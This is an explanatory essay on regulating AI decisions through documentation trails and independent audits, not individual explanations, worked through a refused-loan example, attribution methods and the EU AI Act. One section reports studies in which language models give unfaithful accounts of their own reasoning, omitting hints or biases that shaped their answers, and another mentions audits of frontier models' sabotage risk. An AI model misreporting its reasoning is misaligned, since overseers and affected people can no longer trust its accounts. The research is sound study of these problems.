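# Regulating AI through documentation and independent audits instead of individual explanations

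## What explanations, documentation and audits each provide

Lenders, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. One way to hold these organizations to account is to make them explain each decision to the person it affects. Another is to make them and the companies that build their systems keep records of how they designed, tested and ran each system, and to have outsiders check the records and the system. Legal scholars and computer scientists have pressed for records and outside checks since about 2017, largely because they doubted that explanations alone could hold these organizations to account. Records and outside checks are now also part of a separate debate about the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models.

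An invented loan application shows what each instrument gives. A lender uses a model that estimates, from an applicant's file, how likely that person is to default. The lender's software refuses anyone whose estimate is above 50 per cent. One applicant comes out at 53 per cent, and the lender turns her down. (The 50 per cent rule comes from Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, who note that real credit decisions are less simple.)

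In the United States, federal credit law requires the lender to send the applicant a notice with the "specific reasons" for the refusal. The official sample form lists twenty-four possible reasons, including "length of employment" and "no credit file". If her notice lists a short time in her job and too few credit references, she knows that these facts counted against her, but not how the model weighed them or how it treats other applicants.

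The lender's records cover much that is not in the model. Selbst and Barocas point out that somebody had to decide whether the model should predict default or expected profit, which data to buy, how to treat unusual cases, and what to do with the model's output. They imagine a local credit union that sends every applicant scored between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer to decide. Had this lender done the same, a person would have looked at the application. If managers considered such a rule and dropped it to save money, the records could show that choice, which mattered a great deal to this applicant and would not appear in any account of the model's arithmetic.

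An outside auditor tests the whole system. The auditor might run several thousand past applications through the model again and compare how often the lender refused people of different ethnic groups who were equally likely to repay. The auditor might also check that the model now in use is the one the records describe. An audit can show that one group fares worse, which reading thousands of accurate refusal notices one at a time would not. But the audit report will probably contain nothing about this applicant's file, and it will not help her decide what to change before she applies again.

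### Explainable, traceable, auditable

Writers on AI policy often use "transparent", "explainable" and "auditable" interchangeably, so the terms need defining first.

An individual explanation is an account, given to the person affected, of why an AI system produced one particular decision. It differs from a general description of the system. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, draw the line with a credit-scoring example of their own. Before any decision, a lender can describe the kinds of data its system uses, what the score is for and how the score may affect the terms of a loan. Only afterwards can it normally say which of the applicant's own data counted and with what weight. (A very simple model is an exception: if the lender publishes the whole formula, applicants can work out their result in advance.)

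Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design and data, how it reaches decisions, and where its owner uses it. A company can be transparent to the public, to a regulator, or to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and much of the later argument depends on which of these audiences people mean.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through linked records, called a documentation trail, to the data, the model version and the human choices behind it. Engineers use the word more narrowly. In the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), it concerns how well one can link items that lead to one another, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) goes further and requires records that establish how a system worked, how its makers created it, and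 for what purpose.

An old credit scorecard shows why purpose belongs on that list. Selbst and Barocas take the example from Winnie Taylor, who studied American credit scoring soon after Congress passed the law on refusal notices. The scorecard gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to a year and five months, and 27 points from a year and a half. They had to stay seven and a half years to get back to 39. Anyone with the scorecard could apply this rule by hand, so the model was about as transparent as a model can be. Yet a reader couldn't learn from it why newcomers scored better than people who had been settled for two years. The reader would also need to know what data the designers had, and whether they noticed the oddity and kept it on purpose.

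Even a complete record shows only what happened. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes this point about the engineering standards, which are meant to ensure that each element of a product can be traced to its reason for existing. The record doesn't establish whether that reason is a good one, so somebody has to judge it.

Auditability is the capacity of a system and its development process to undergo an independent check against set criteria. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that a system can have this capacity whether or not it is transparent or explainable. Suppose the loan model combines several hundred variables in a way that its own engineers cannot put into words. An auditor with access to the model, a set of outcomes and decent records can still feed it pairs of applications that differ in one respect, count refusals and defaults by group, and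 find out who approved the 50 per cent rule and on what evidence. The auditor does not need to know why the model gave one applicant 53 rather than 48. Conversely, a lender with a ten-line scorecard and no records has an explainable system that an auditor can test only in part, because nobody can reconstruct where the ten lines came from.

Explainability can still help auditors. Verma and colleagues count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing, and say that explainability makes a system easier to audit. An auditor who finds a gap between two groups of borrowers will want to know what causes it, but may have to guess if the model is opaque. Audits are therefore independent of explanations only in the sense that they can establish facts about a system's behaviour and its owner's conduct without first explaining the mechanism.

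### Who does the auditing

An audit compares how something performs with what somebody has said it should do. Who makes the comparison matters as much as the method. Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company being audited (the auditee), a scheme that *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) borrows from other industries.

In a first-party or internal audit, the company examines its own product. For example, a lender's risk department might test the loan model before launch. The team has full access and can get faults fixed before anyone is wrongly denied a loan. However, Raji and colleagues find that internal teams tend to focus on the concerns of regulators and customers, because those create liability, rather than those of people who never chose the product. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias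 and misinformation. Verma and colleagues add that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside the company.

A second-party audit is a check by a business partner, or by someone the partner hires. If the lender bought its model from a software firm, it could send a specialist to test whether the model does what the contract promises. A city that buys facial recognition software could do the same. The audit serves the buyer's interests, and a lender might be content with a model that predicts default well but treats some borrowers badly.

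A third-party audit is a check against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor uses the system. Raji and colleagues count as third parties both the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar and the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical AI tools before sale and can keep them off the market. Some people would also call a consultant on the company's payroll a third party, though Raji and colleagues doubt that such a person provides external oversight. Readers therefore learn little from the label "third-party" unless they also know who chose the auditor and who pays.

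The classification excludes journalists, academics and campaigners who test a system uninvited, since by convention their work is not an audit, but they have made many of the best-known discoveries. The US standards agency NIST had good access to commercial facial recognition systems and tested them regularly for years, but it missed large differences in error rates between demographic groups because it did not measure them. It began to do so after outside researchers published a study called Gender Shades, and found error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces.

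### How the proposal took shape

The argument for audits grew out of a dispute over European data protection law. After the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, many commentators said it gave people a right to an explanation of any automated decision. Wachter and colleagues replied that the binding text gave only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that the right to an explanation was not "illusory". Wachter and colleagues expected trade secrets to limit any explanation a company gave, and they thought some systems were too complex for a lay person to follow. Ideally, they wanted a trusted third party to examine the system, including the grounds for particular decisions, on behalf of the people affected while protecting the company's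 secrets.

They did not offer this as a replacement for a right to explanation, since the same list of recommendations opens with a call to write that right into the binding part of the law. Edwards and Veale (2017) went further in *Slave to the Algorithm?*. They observed that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm done by algorithms typically comes from how a system sorts people into groups. They feared that explanation rights would create a "transparency fallacy", in which people hold a right to information that brings them no remedy. They suggested that lawmakers should worry less about individual rights on demand and more about building better systems and empowering regulators and civil society groups to review a system "in the round".

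Selbst and Barocas made the case for documentation, which gives a reviewer of the whole system something to examine. They distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and non-intuitive if its rules are clear but rest on patterns that match no familiar account of cause and effect. Explanation helps with the first problem but does little for the second. They imagine a lender that scores people on social media data and refuses Black applicants more often. In court, the lender must show a business need for its method. If the lead engineer can only testify that the lender found a connection in the data, the judge can't tell whether it looked for an equally accurate method with less effect on Black applicants. The judge could learn this from a record of the options the designers considered and rejected.

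Some abuses arise entirely from how a model is used. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender who uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved neighbourhoods who will accept an excessive interest rate. The prediction may be flawless, so one can detect the abuse only by looking at how the lender uses it.

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) drew on accident investigation, taking the aircraft flight recorder as their model. The group, which included NASA staff and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, proposed a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail that lets investigators reconstruct a failure, and a check that the system obeys local rules. They argued that developers could disclose known risks and what they had done about them even where nobody can explain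 the algorithm. They wanted rules that an auditor could mark as met or not met, much as in financial accounting, which would make audits cheaper to run on a large scale. An auditor can check this way whether a lender logged every decision, but not whether its model is fair enough until someone has set a measure of fairness and a limit.

By 2022 algorithm auditing had many supporters, but Raji and colleagues warned that audits alone were unlikely to deliver accountability. They compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, food, health and the environment, and found that the schemes differed widely in how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what must happen after the report. AI auditing compared especially badly on access. Every established scheme they surveyed gave auditors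 some way to see confidential information, whereas outsiders examining AI products had struggled to get it.

### Decisions about people, and the safety of frontier models

Nearly all of this early work concerned automated decisions or physical systems such as cars and aircraft. People have since begun using the word "audit" in a setting with a different structure, and arguments that hold in one setting do not always hold in the other.

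The loan model is used for automated decisions about people, where each case has an identifiable person, a decision and a date. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. In this setting, audits compete with individual explanations for lawmakers' attention and companies' compliance budgets. If lawmakers replaced individual explanations with audits, applicants would lose what they get at present, which is at least a list of reasons.

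A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the exact definition varies between laws. The public's worry about such a company is often that its models might help someone build a weapon, or might act against its intentions in ways that end in catastrophe. These risks don't involve a decision about a particular person, and there is often no event to explain, only the company's claim that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes such a claim about the models that the AI company Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It rates as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that these models would, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one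 by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

Here the alternative to an audit is the company's own report. An outside reviewer checks the company's argument, ideally with access to evidence the public doesn't have. METR (2026), for example, worked from an unredacted version when it reviewed a later Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. An outside review can also cover more than a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside their own businesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise covers the safety and security practices of whole companies.

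The two kinds of auditor also work with different evidence. A lender's auditor can count thousands of decisions and eventually learn which borrowers repaid. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a frontier AI auditor has to judge whether the company's tests would have caught a problem and whether its reasoning is sound. Competent auditors therefore have more room to disagree honestly, and they depend more on what the company chooses to show them.

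The boundary is not sharp. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, there is a particular act to trace, and the customer is owed an account of it, even if the agent runs on a frontier model. The flight recorder is again a good comparison here, and the customer is in much the same position as the refused borrower.

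## Why explaining single decisions is a weak basis for regulation

A lender that refuses an applicant has to work out its reasons before it can give them. If it uses a short scorecard, a clerk can see which answers lowered the applicant's score. If it uses a model that combines several hundred variables, it will usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, produced afterwards by a separate method that approximates how the model reached its output. These methods can give several defensible explanations of one decision, and the lender can choose among them. Even an explanation that everyone accepted would leave out much of what a regulator needs to know.

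### How attribution methods divide up a decision

Many popular methods use feature attribution, which gives each feature of an application, such as income or time in the job, a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. Two of the most widely used are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

LIME explains a decision about one applicant by approximating the model for cases similar to hers. The software makes many altered copies of her file, runs each one through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Whoever runs the software must choose how many copies to make and set the bandwidth, which determines how fast the weight falls as copies become less similar.

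SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this applicant's result and the average result in a reference group. The software adds the applicant's features one at a time, fills in the missing ones from the reference group, and measures how much each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

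A very small model shows how the methods can part ways. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has spent less than a year in her job or has too few credit references. The model outputs 1 (refuse) if either mark is present and 0 if neither is. The applicant has both. Write v(job) for the output when only the job mark is present, and so on, and take a reference group of people with neither mark. There are two possible orders, job first or references first, so the Shapley value of the job mark is

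½ × [v(job) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(references)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

By symmetry, the references mark also gets 0.5.

A simpler method removes one feature at a time and keeps the rest of the file unchanged. For the job mark, this gives v(both) − v(references) = 1 − 1 = 0, because the model would still refuse her based on the references mark alone. The references mark also gets 0, because the job mark alone would be enough for a refusal.

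Neither result is a mistake. Shapley values have to add up to the whole gap, which is 1, so the two marks must share it. Removing one feature at a time measures whether that feature made the difference on its own, and neither did. A weighted linear fit like LIME's gives each mark a value between 0 and 0.5, depending on the bandwidth. If a copy with one mark removed counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both removed a sixteenth, each mark gets 0.2. SHAP's result also depends on the reference group. If the lender compares her with people who all have too few references, the model refuses everybody in the group, so there is no gap to share and SHAP also gives each mark 0.

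Suppose a loan applicant complains that the lender's rule about time in the job works against recent immigrants. The lender can answer, with a correct calculation, that her time in the job made no difference to the outcome. If it would rather appear to have weighed two factors equally, it can report 0.5 for each.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one method and weighed against it according to another. The researchers then compared six methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. They also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked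 which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### When the lender does the explaining

An engineer debugging a model can tolerate disagreement between explanation methods, because she can run several, examine where they differ, and probably learn something. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative setting, because everyone involved wants the most useful explanation. A loan refusal is an adversarial setting. The lender knows that the applicant may want to use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so.

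The lender can also choose among many possible explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that, for a complicated model, there is no mathematically unique answer to how much each feature contributed. When they ran four attribution methods on the same person and model, the methods ranked the features markedly differently. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model had made it. Bordt and colleagues also trained one classifier on breast cancer data and another of the same type on randomly assigned labels. The first was 96 per cent accurate and the second had learned nothing useful, but it was hard to tell from their SHAP explanations which was which.

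A lender can therefore shape an explanation without lying, by choosing the method, settings, reference group or model. The applicant sees only the explanation the lender sends her. Researchers have also shown that companies can deliberately manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on, but explanations are a weak basis for regulation even if no company does this.

A regulator could prescribe one method with fixed settings, much as accounting rules prescribe how to value inventory. This would stop companies from picking the version they like best, even if the prescribed method weren't the only correct one. But the lender would still choose the model and its training data, and explanations vary with these even when decisions hardly change.

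An examiner would also have to check that the lender had followed the convention, which requires at least submitting test applications and seeing how the model decides them. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing how the model treats different groups. They admit that nobody yet knows how much an examiner can establish this way. Even with the source code and training data, a thorough examination might take more staff than most examiners have.

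Their argument is convincing for examiners, who can test the model by sending it files. It applies less well to the applicant, who can't do this. An explanation may be the only information she gets, and she has to trust the company she is in dispute with to make it accurate.

### What an accurate explanation leaves out

Even if all these problems were solved and each person received a true and complete account of her case, some serious faults would still not show up in it.

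The best-known example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that selects patients for programmes of extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

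Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and its forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. Accurate cost forecasts therefore understated how ill Black patients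 were.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection, swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so a real replacement model would achieve less. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, switching the target from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers and found that a target combining health and cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

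A Black patient just below the cut-off might ask why she did not qualify. An accurate explanation would list the diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills that made her predicted costs low, and race would not be on the list. Even if she compared explanations with other patients, she could find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when someone compares many patients' scores with a separate measure of their health. An expert who read one line of documentation stating that the software predicts cost would have known where to look, but not how large the disparity was.

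### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. If this text were a reliable record of what produced the answer, a lender could provide it instead of using a post-hoc method to explain the decision.

A model can describe a different procedure from the one it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity showed a mix of ordinary addition and something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

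Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it skips minor internal steps. They estimate that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as a true account of the model's workings, for example to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so.

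Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered each question once without help and then again with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Another AI model then judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint's influence in its chain of thought.

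On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5 per cent of those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The numbers depend on the judge, since a different scoring method put the overall average at 82.6 per cent.

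Another of Young's measurements matters more to a refused applicant, because many systems show users only the final answer and hide the chain of thought. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Someone with access to the logs could often have found the real influence when someone who saw only the answer could not.

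In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for factors that shifted the models' decisions but that the models rarely mentioned when explaining them. In one test, they added a sentence about religion to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

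In the hiring test, all seven models had at least one unmentioned factor of this kind, with effects of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The gender and race effects favoured women and Black candidates. Some of these findings may be noise, because about a third of the effects across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. The evidence for the religion effect was much stronger.

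*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching it for particular words can mislead. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, since any summary leaves things out. But a person who suspects discrimination needs to know about the very factor the summary omits.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A second model predicted how the first would answer a slightly changed question, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, so they contain information about the models' behaviour. This is compatible with the loan results, because a factor that changes a few decisions in a hundred hardly affects how predictable a model is on average, but it may have decided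 the case of the person who complains.

Looking inside the model has not solved the problem so far. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that turn a model's internal states into words or labelled features. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had deliberately trained unusual behaviour into the model.

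Changing the prompt and running the model again did work. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent guessed that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error and replaced them with "a" and "b", after which the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind cost about one to two dollars. Outsiders with permission to run the system can do the same, whether or not its explanations of its own behavior are accurate.

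Many of the models in these experiments are at least a generation old, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. But the studies show why a regulator should measure faithfulness for each system before relying on its explanations.

### Who has to do the checking

Explanations also leave much of the enforcement to the person affected. To complain successfully, an applicant who is refused a loan has to understand the notice, suspect that something is wrong, find out how the lender treated people like her, and argue her case against a company with engineers and lawyers. She may have only a few evenings for this and probably has no experience of it. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy" because of this sort of difficulty. Bordt and colleagues add that enforcement of European data protection law is weak in general, and that an explainer who deals with someone only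 once has little reason to be truthful. A lender may never hear from a refused applicant again, whereas a doctor who gives a patient bad explanations may lose the patient's trust over the years.

Applicants could pool their notices and look for patterns, but someone would have to organise the applicants, and they would be doing an auditor's job with far less data than an auditor could demand.

An explanation can even discourage people from complaining. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) cite research in which explanations made people trust a system more when its recommendation was wrong. They want regulators to put more weight on validation, meaning tests of whether a system's outputs are reliable and consistent, and to have independent third parties evaluate high-risk systems. This would move much of the work to people with the time and training for it. They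 also warn against companies using validation as an excuse to keep systems opaque where explaining them is affordable and useful.

This suggests that a regulator will miss many faults if it waits for individuals to find them. The applicant may still be morally or legally owed an explanation.

### Simpler models, counterfactuals and disclosure

One technical reply comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Examples include short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and models that add up a separate score for each feature. With such a model, the calculation itself is the explanation, so the lender can't choose between rival approximations.

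Interpretable models are a strong answer to the disagreement problem, at least for data that fit in a table. Complex models are often more accurate, but the difference can be small. On a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues got 76 per cent accuracy from a complex model and 74 per cent from logistic regression, a much simpler method. They recommend interpretable models wherever society is unwilling to give the company any discretion. They also expect these models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposed interests.

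Interpretable models would not have prevented the failure in the health care software, because the fault was the choice to predict cost. A decision tree that predicted cost accurately would also have underestimated Black patients' needs. A doctor might have spotted the problem sooner in an interpretable model, but only by asking whether cost was the right target. There is also no obvious interpretable substitute for a language model that reads letters and contracts.

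Another reply is to keep the complex model but change the kind of explanation. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. An applicant might learn that she would have got a loan if her income had been €10,000 higher. Software finds such explanations by searching for a case close to hers that the model decides the other way. The company doesn't have to publish the model, and the applicant learns something she may be able to act on.

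In the small loan example, a counterfactual explanation works better than either attribution method. The smallest change that reverses the refusal is to fix both marks, so a correct counterfactual would show the applicant that she needs to stay in her job for a year and build up her credit references. She would not learn this from attribution scores of 0.5 and 0.5, let alone from 0 and 0.

The same structure is common in real rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an application for American public housing from a family that had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. When asked to explain the decision, the small language model Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

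Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules covering benefits, student aid and access to computer systems. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision. For refusals with more than one reason, explanations from the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Pass rates fell when four or more independent reasons applied. Checking whether the cited reason was true barely helped identify the explanations that failed, because a true reason can be incomplete. Asking the model to list every rule behind the refusal helped the open models that had room to improve.

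These are good results for the best current models, but the models were describing published rules that they could read, which is a different task from explaining their own decisions. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the counterfactuals that language models gave for their own decisions were at best trivial and at worst misleading. A trivial counterfactual is like telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she were a millionaire.

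Counterfactuals again let the lender choose which explanation to give. On the German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, with no principled way to pick one. A lender could tell the applicant about her income and not mention that a different postcode would also have changed the decision. The advice may also go out of date. For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. If the lender replaces its model before she reapplies, she may have spent a year following advice that no longer works. Counterfactuals are therefore useful advice when they are correct and current, but a poor way to find out whether the lender behaved properly.

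The last reply, from Almada (2023) in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, is that disclosure is a precondition for explanations rather than an alternative to them. Almada doubts that publishing source code or requiring interpretable models would do much to help people understand. Disclosing how a company developed and uses its system matters more, because it leaves much less room to manipulate explanations.

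This fits the evidence better than choosing between explaining and documenting. Suppose the lender had to record its explanation method, settings, reference group and model version before it made any decisions. An examiner could then rerun the applicant's explanation and check that the lender had produced it in the same way as everyone else's. The lender would still have plenty of freedom in building the model, as Bordt and colleagues would object. The applicant would still receive only one of several defensible explanations for her refusal, but the lender could no longer choose which one after reading her complaint.

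## What the documentation trail records and how a decision is traced

A lender's record of its explanation method, written before it makes any decisions, is one entry in a documentation trail. A full trail has about seven kinds of record, which different people write at different times.

| Record | Who writes it, and when | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Whoever collects or buys the data, before training | Where did the data come from, and who is missing from it? |
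| Model card or system card | The developer, at release | What is the system for, and how well does it work for different groups? |
| Risk assessment | The developer before release, and the organisation using the system before first use | What could go wrong, and what did the company do about it? |
| Test results | The test team, before release and after each change | Did this version stay within the limits set for it? |
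| Change history | Engineers and managers, at each change | Which version was running, and how did it differ from the last one? |
| Approval | The manager with authority to release the system | Who accepted the remaining problems, and on what evidence? |
| Log | The system itself, at each decision | What went in, what came out, and which version produced it? |

### What goes into each record

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. A dataset's datasheet answers questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and who maintains it. For a lender, the most important answers are often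 about who is missing from the data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its own records contain no repayment outcomes for applicants it rejected.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards, short documents that give a trained model's intended use, the uses it does not suit, and test results broken down by group. But a loan decision also depends on the approval cut-off, the data feed and perhaps a loan officer. Some developers therefore write system cards, which cover the model together with the software and safeguards around it. Frontier developers usually publish a system card with each major model, and much of it concerns safety tests.

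*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers a risk assessment catalogue for both developers and auditors. The developer analyses each risk, sets objectives, fixes criteria for meeting them, and only then lists the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. The order matters because a developer who chooses the criteria after seeing the test results can always pass.

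A test result is of little use later unless it names the model version, the test data, the measure and the limit. Failed tests belong in the file too, since they show what the company knew when it released the system.

Version control automatically gives software engineers much of the change history by keeping every past state of the code. However, a manager can move the cut-off from 55 to 50 per cent on a settings screen, or a data supplier can change what it delivers, without anyone changing the code. Either change could reverse more decisions than a month of programming. This is one reason to record what the organisation does as well as what the software does, which Verma and colleagues call "reviewability" and include in their notion of auditability.

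### Tracing the refused loan

Suppose the refused applicant complains eight months later, and an examiner starts with only the decision number on her notice.

The number leads to a log entry. The entry contains the time of the decision, the inputs as the model received them (including nine months in her job and two credit references), the estimate of 53 per cent, the cut-off of 50 per cent, and the model version, 4.2. It also shows that no loan officer looked at the application. The examiner compares the inputs with her application and the credit report the lender bought, and they match. If a clerk had typed nine months instead of nineteen, the inquiry could have ended here with a corrected file and a new decision.

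The examiner then runs the same inputs through a stored copy of version 4.2 and gets 53 per cent, the same figure as in the log. The change history shows that version 4.2 replaced version 4.1 three weeks before she applied, so the examiner also runs her inputs through 4.1 and gets 48 per cent. She would have got the loan if she had submitted the same application a month earlier.

The entry for version 4.2 lists training data from a new supplier. According to its datasheet, the supplier leaves out references from foreign banks. The applicant moved from abroad, and three of her five references are foreign. The test report shows that 4.2 predicted defaults better than 4.1 overall and about equally well for men and women, but the testers did not check how well it predicted defaults for recent immigrants.

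The last record is the approval, which the head of credit risk signed. It has an attached proposal to send every applicant scored between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. She rejected the proposal because of the staff it would need.

The examiner now has a specific suspicion about a group of people, knows whom to interview, and can pull every refusal under version 4.2 where the supplier dropped foreign references. This evidence does not prove that the refusal was unlawful, or even mistaken, since version 4.2 may well be the better model.

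Every step depended on an identifier from the step before. Without the logged inputs, the examiner would have to reconstruct them from a credit file that has changed over eight months. Without the version number, the examiner might infer the version from the date of the decision, but not if the lender ran both versions at once during the changeover. If nobody had kept a copy of version 4.1, the examiner could not discover that the new version made the difference. With both models but no record of their training data, the examiner could see that the estimate rose from 48 to 53 but not why.

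Missing human records cause different problems. If the test report is missing, the examiner can still test for a disparity now, but can't tell whether the lender looked for one before release. If the approval is missing, the lender can say that "the system" changed, and the examiner won't see the proposal for a loan officer's review. A company could hold all seven kinds of document and still be unable to trace a decision if its logs don't record the model version or its test reports refer only to "the current model".

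All of this assumes that the records are genuine and that nobody rewrote them after the complaint arrived.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this trail for high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer as the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds its own model for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

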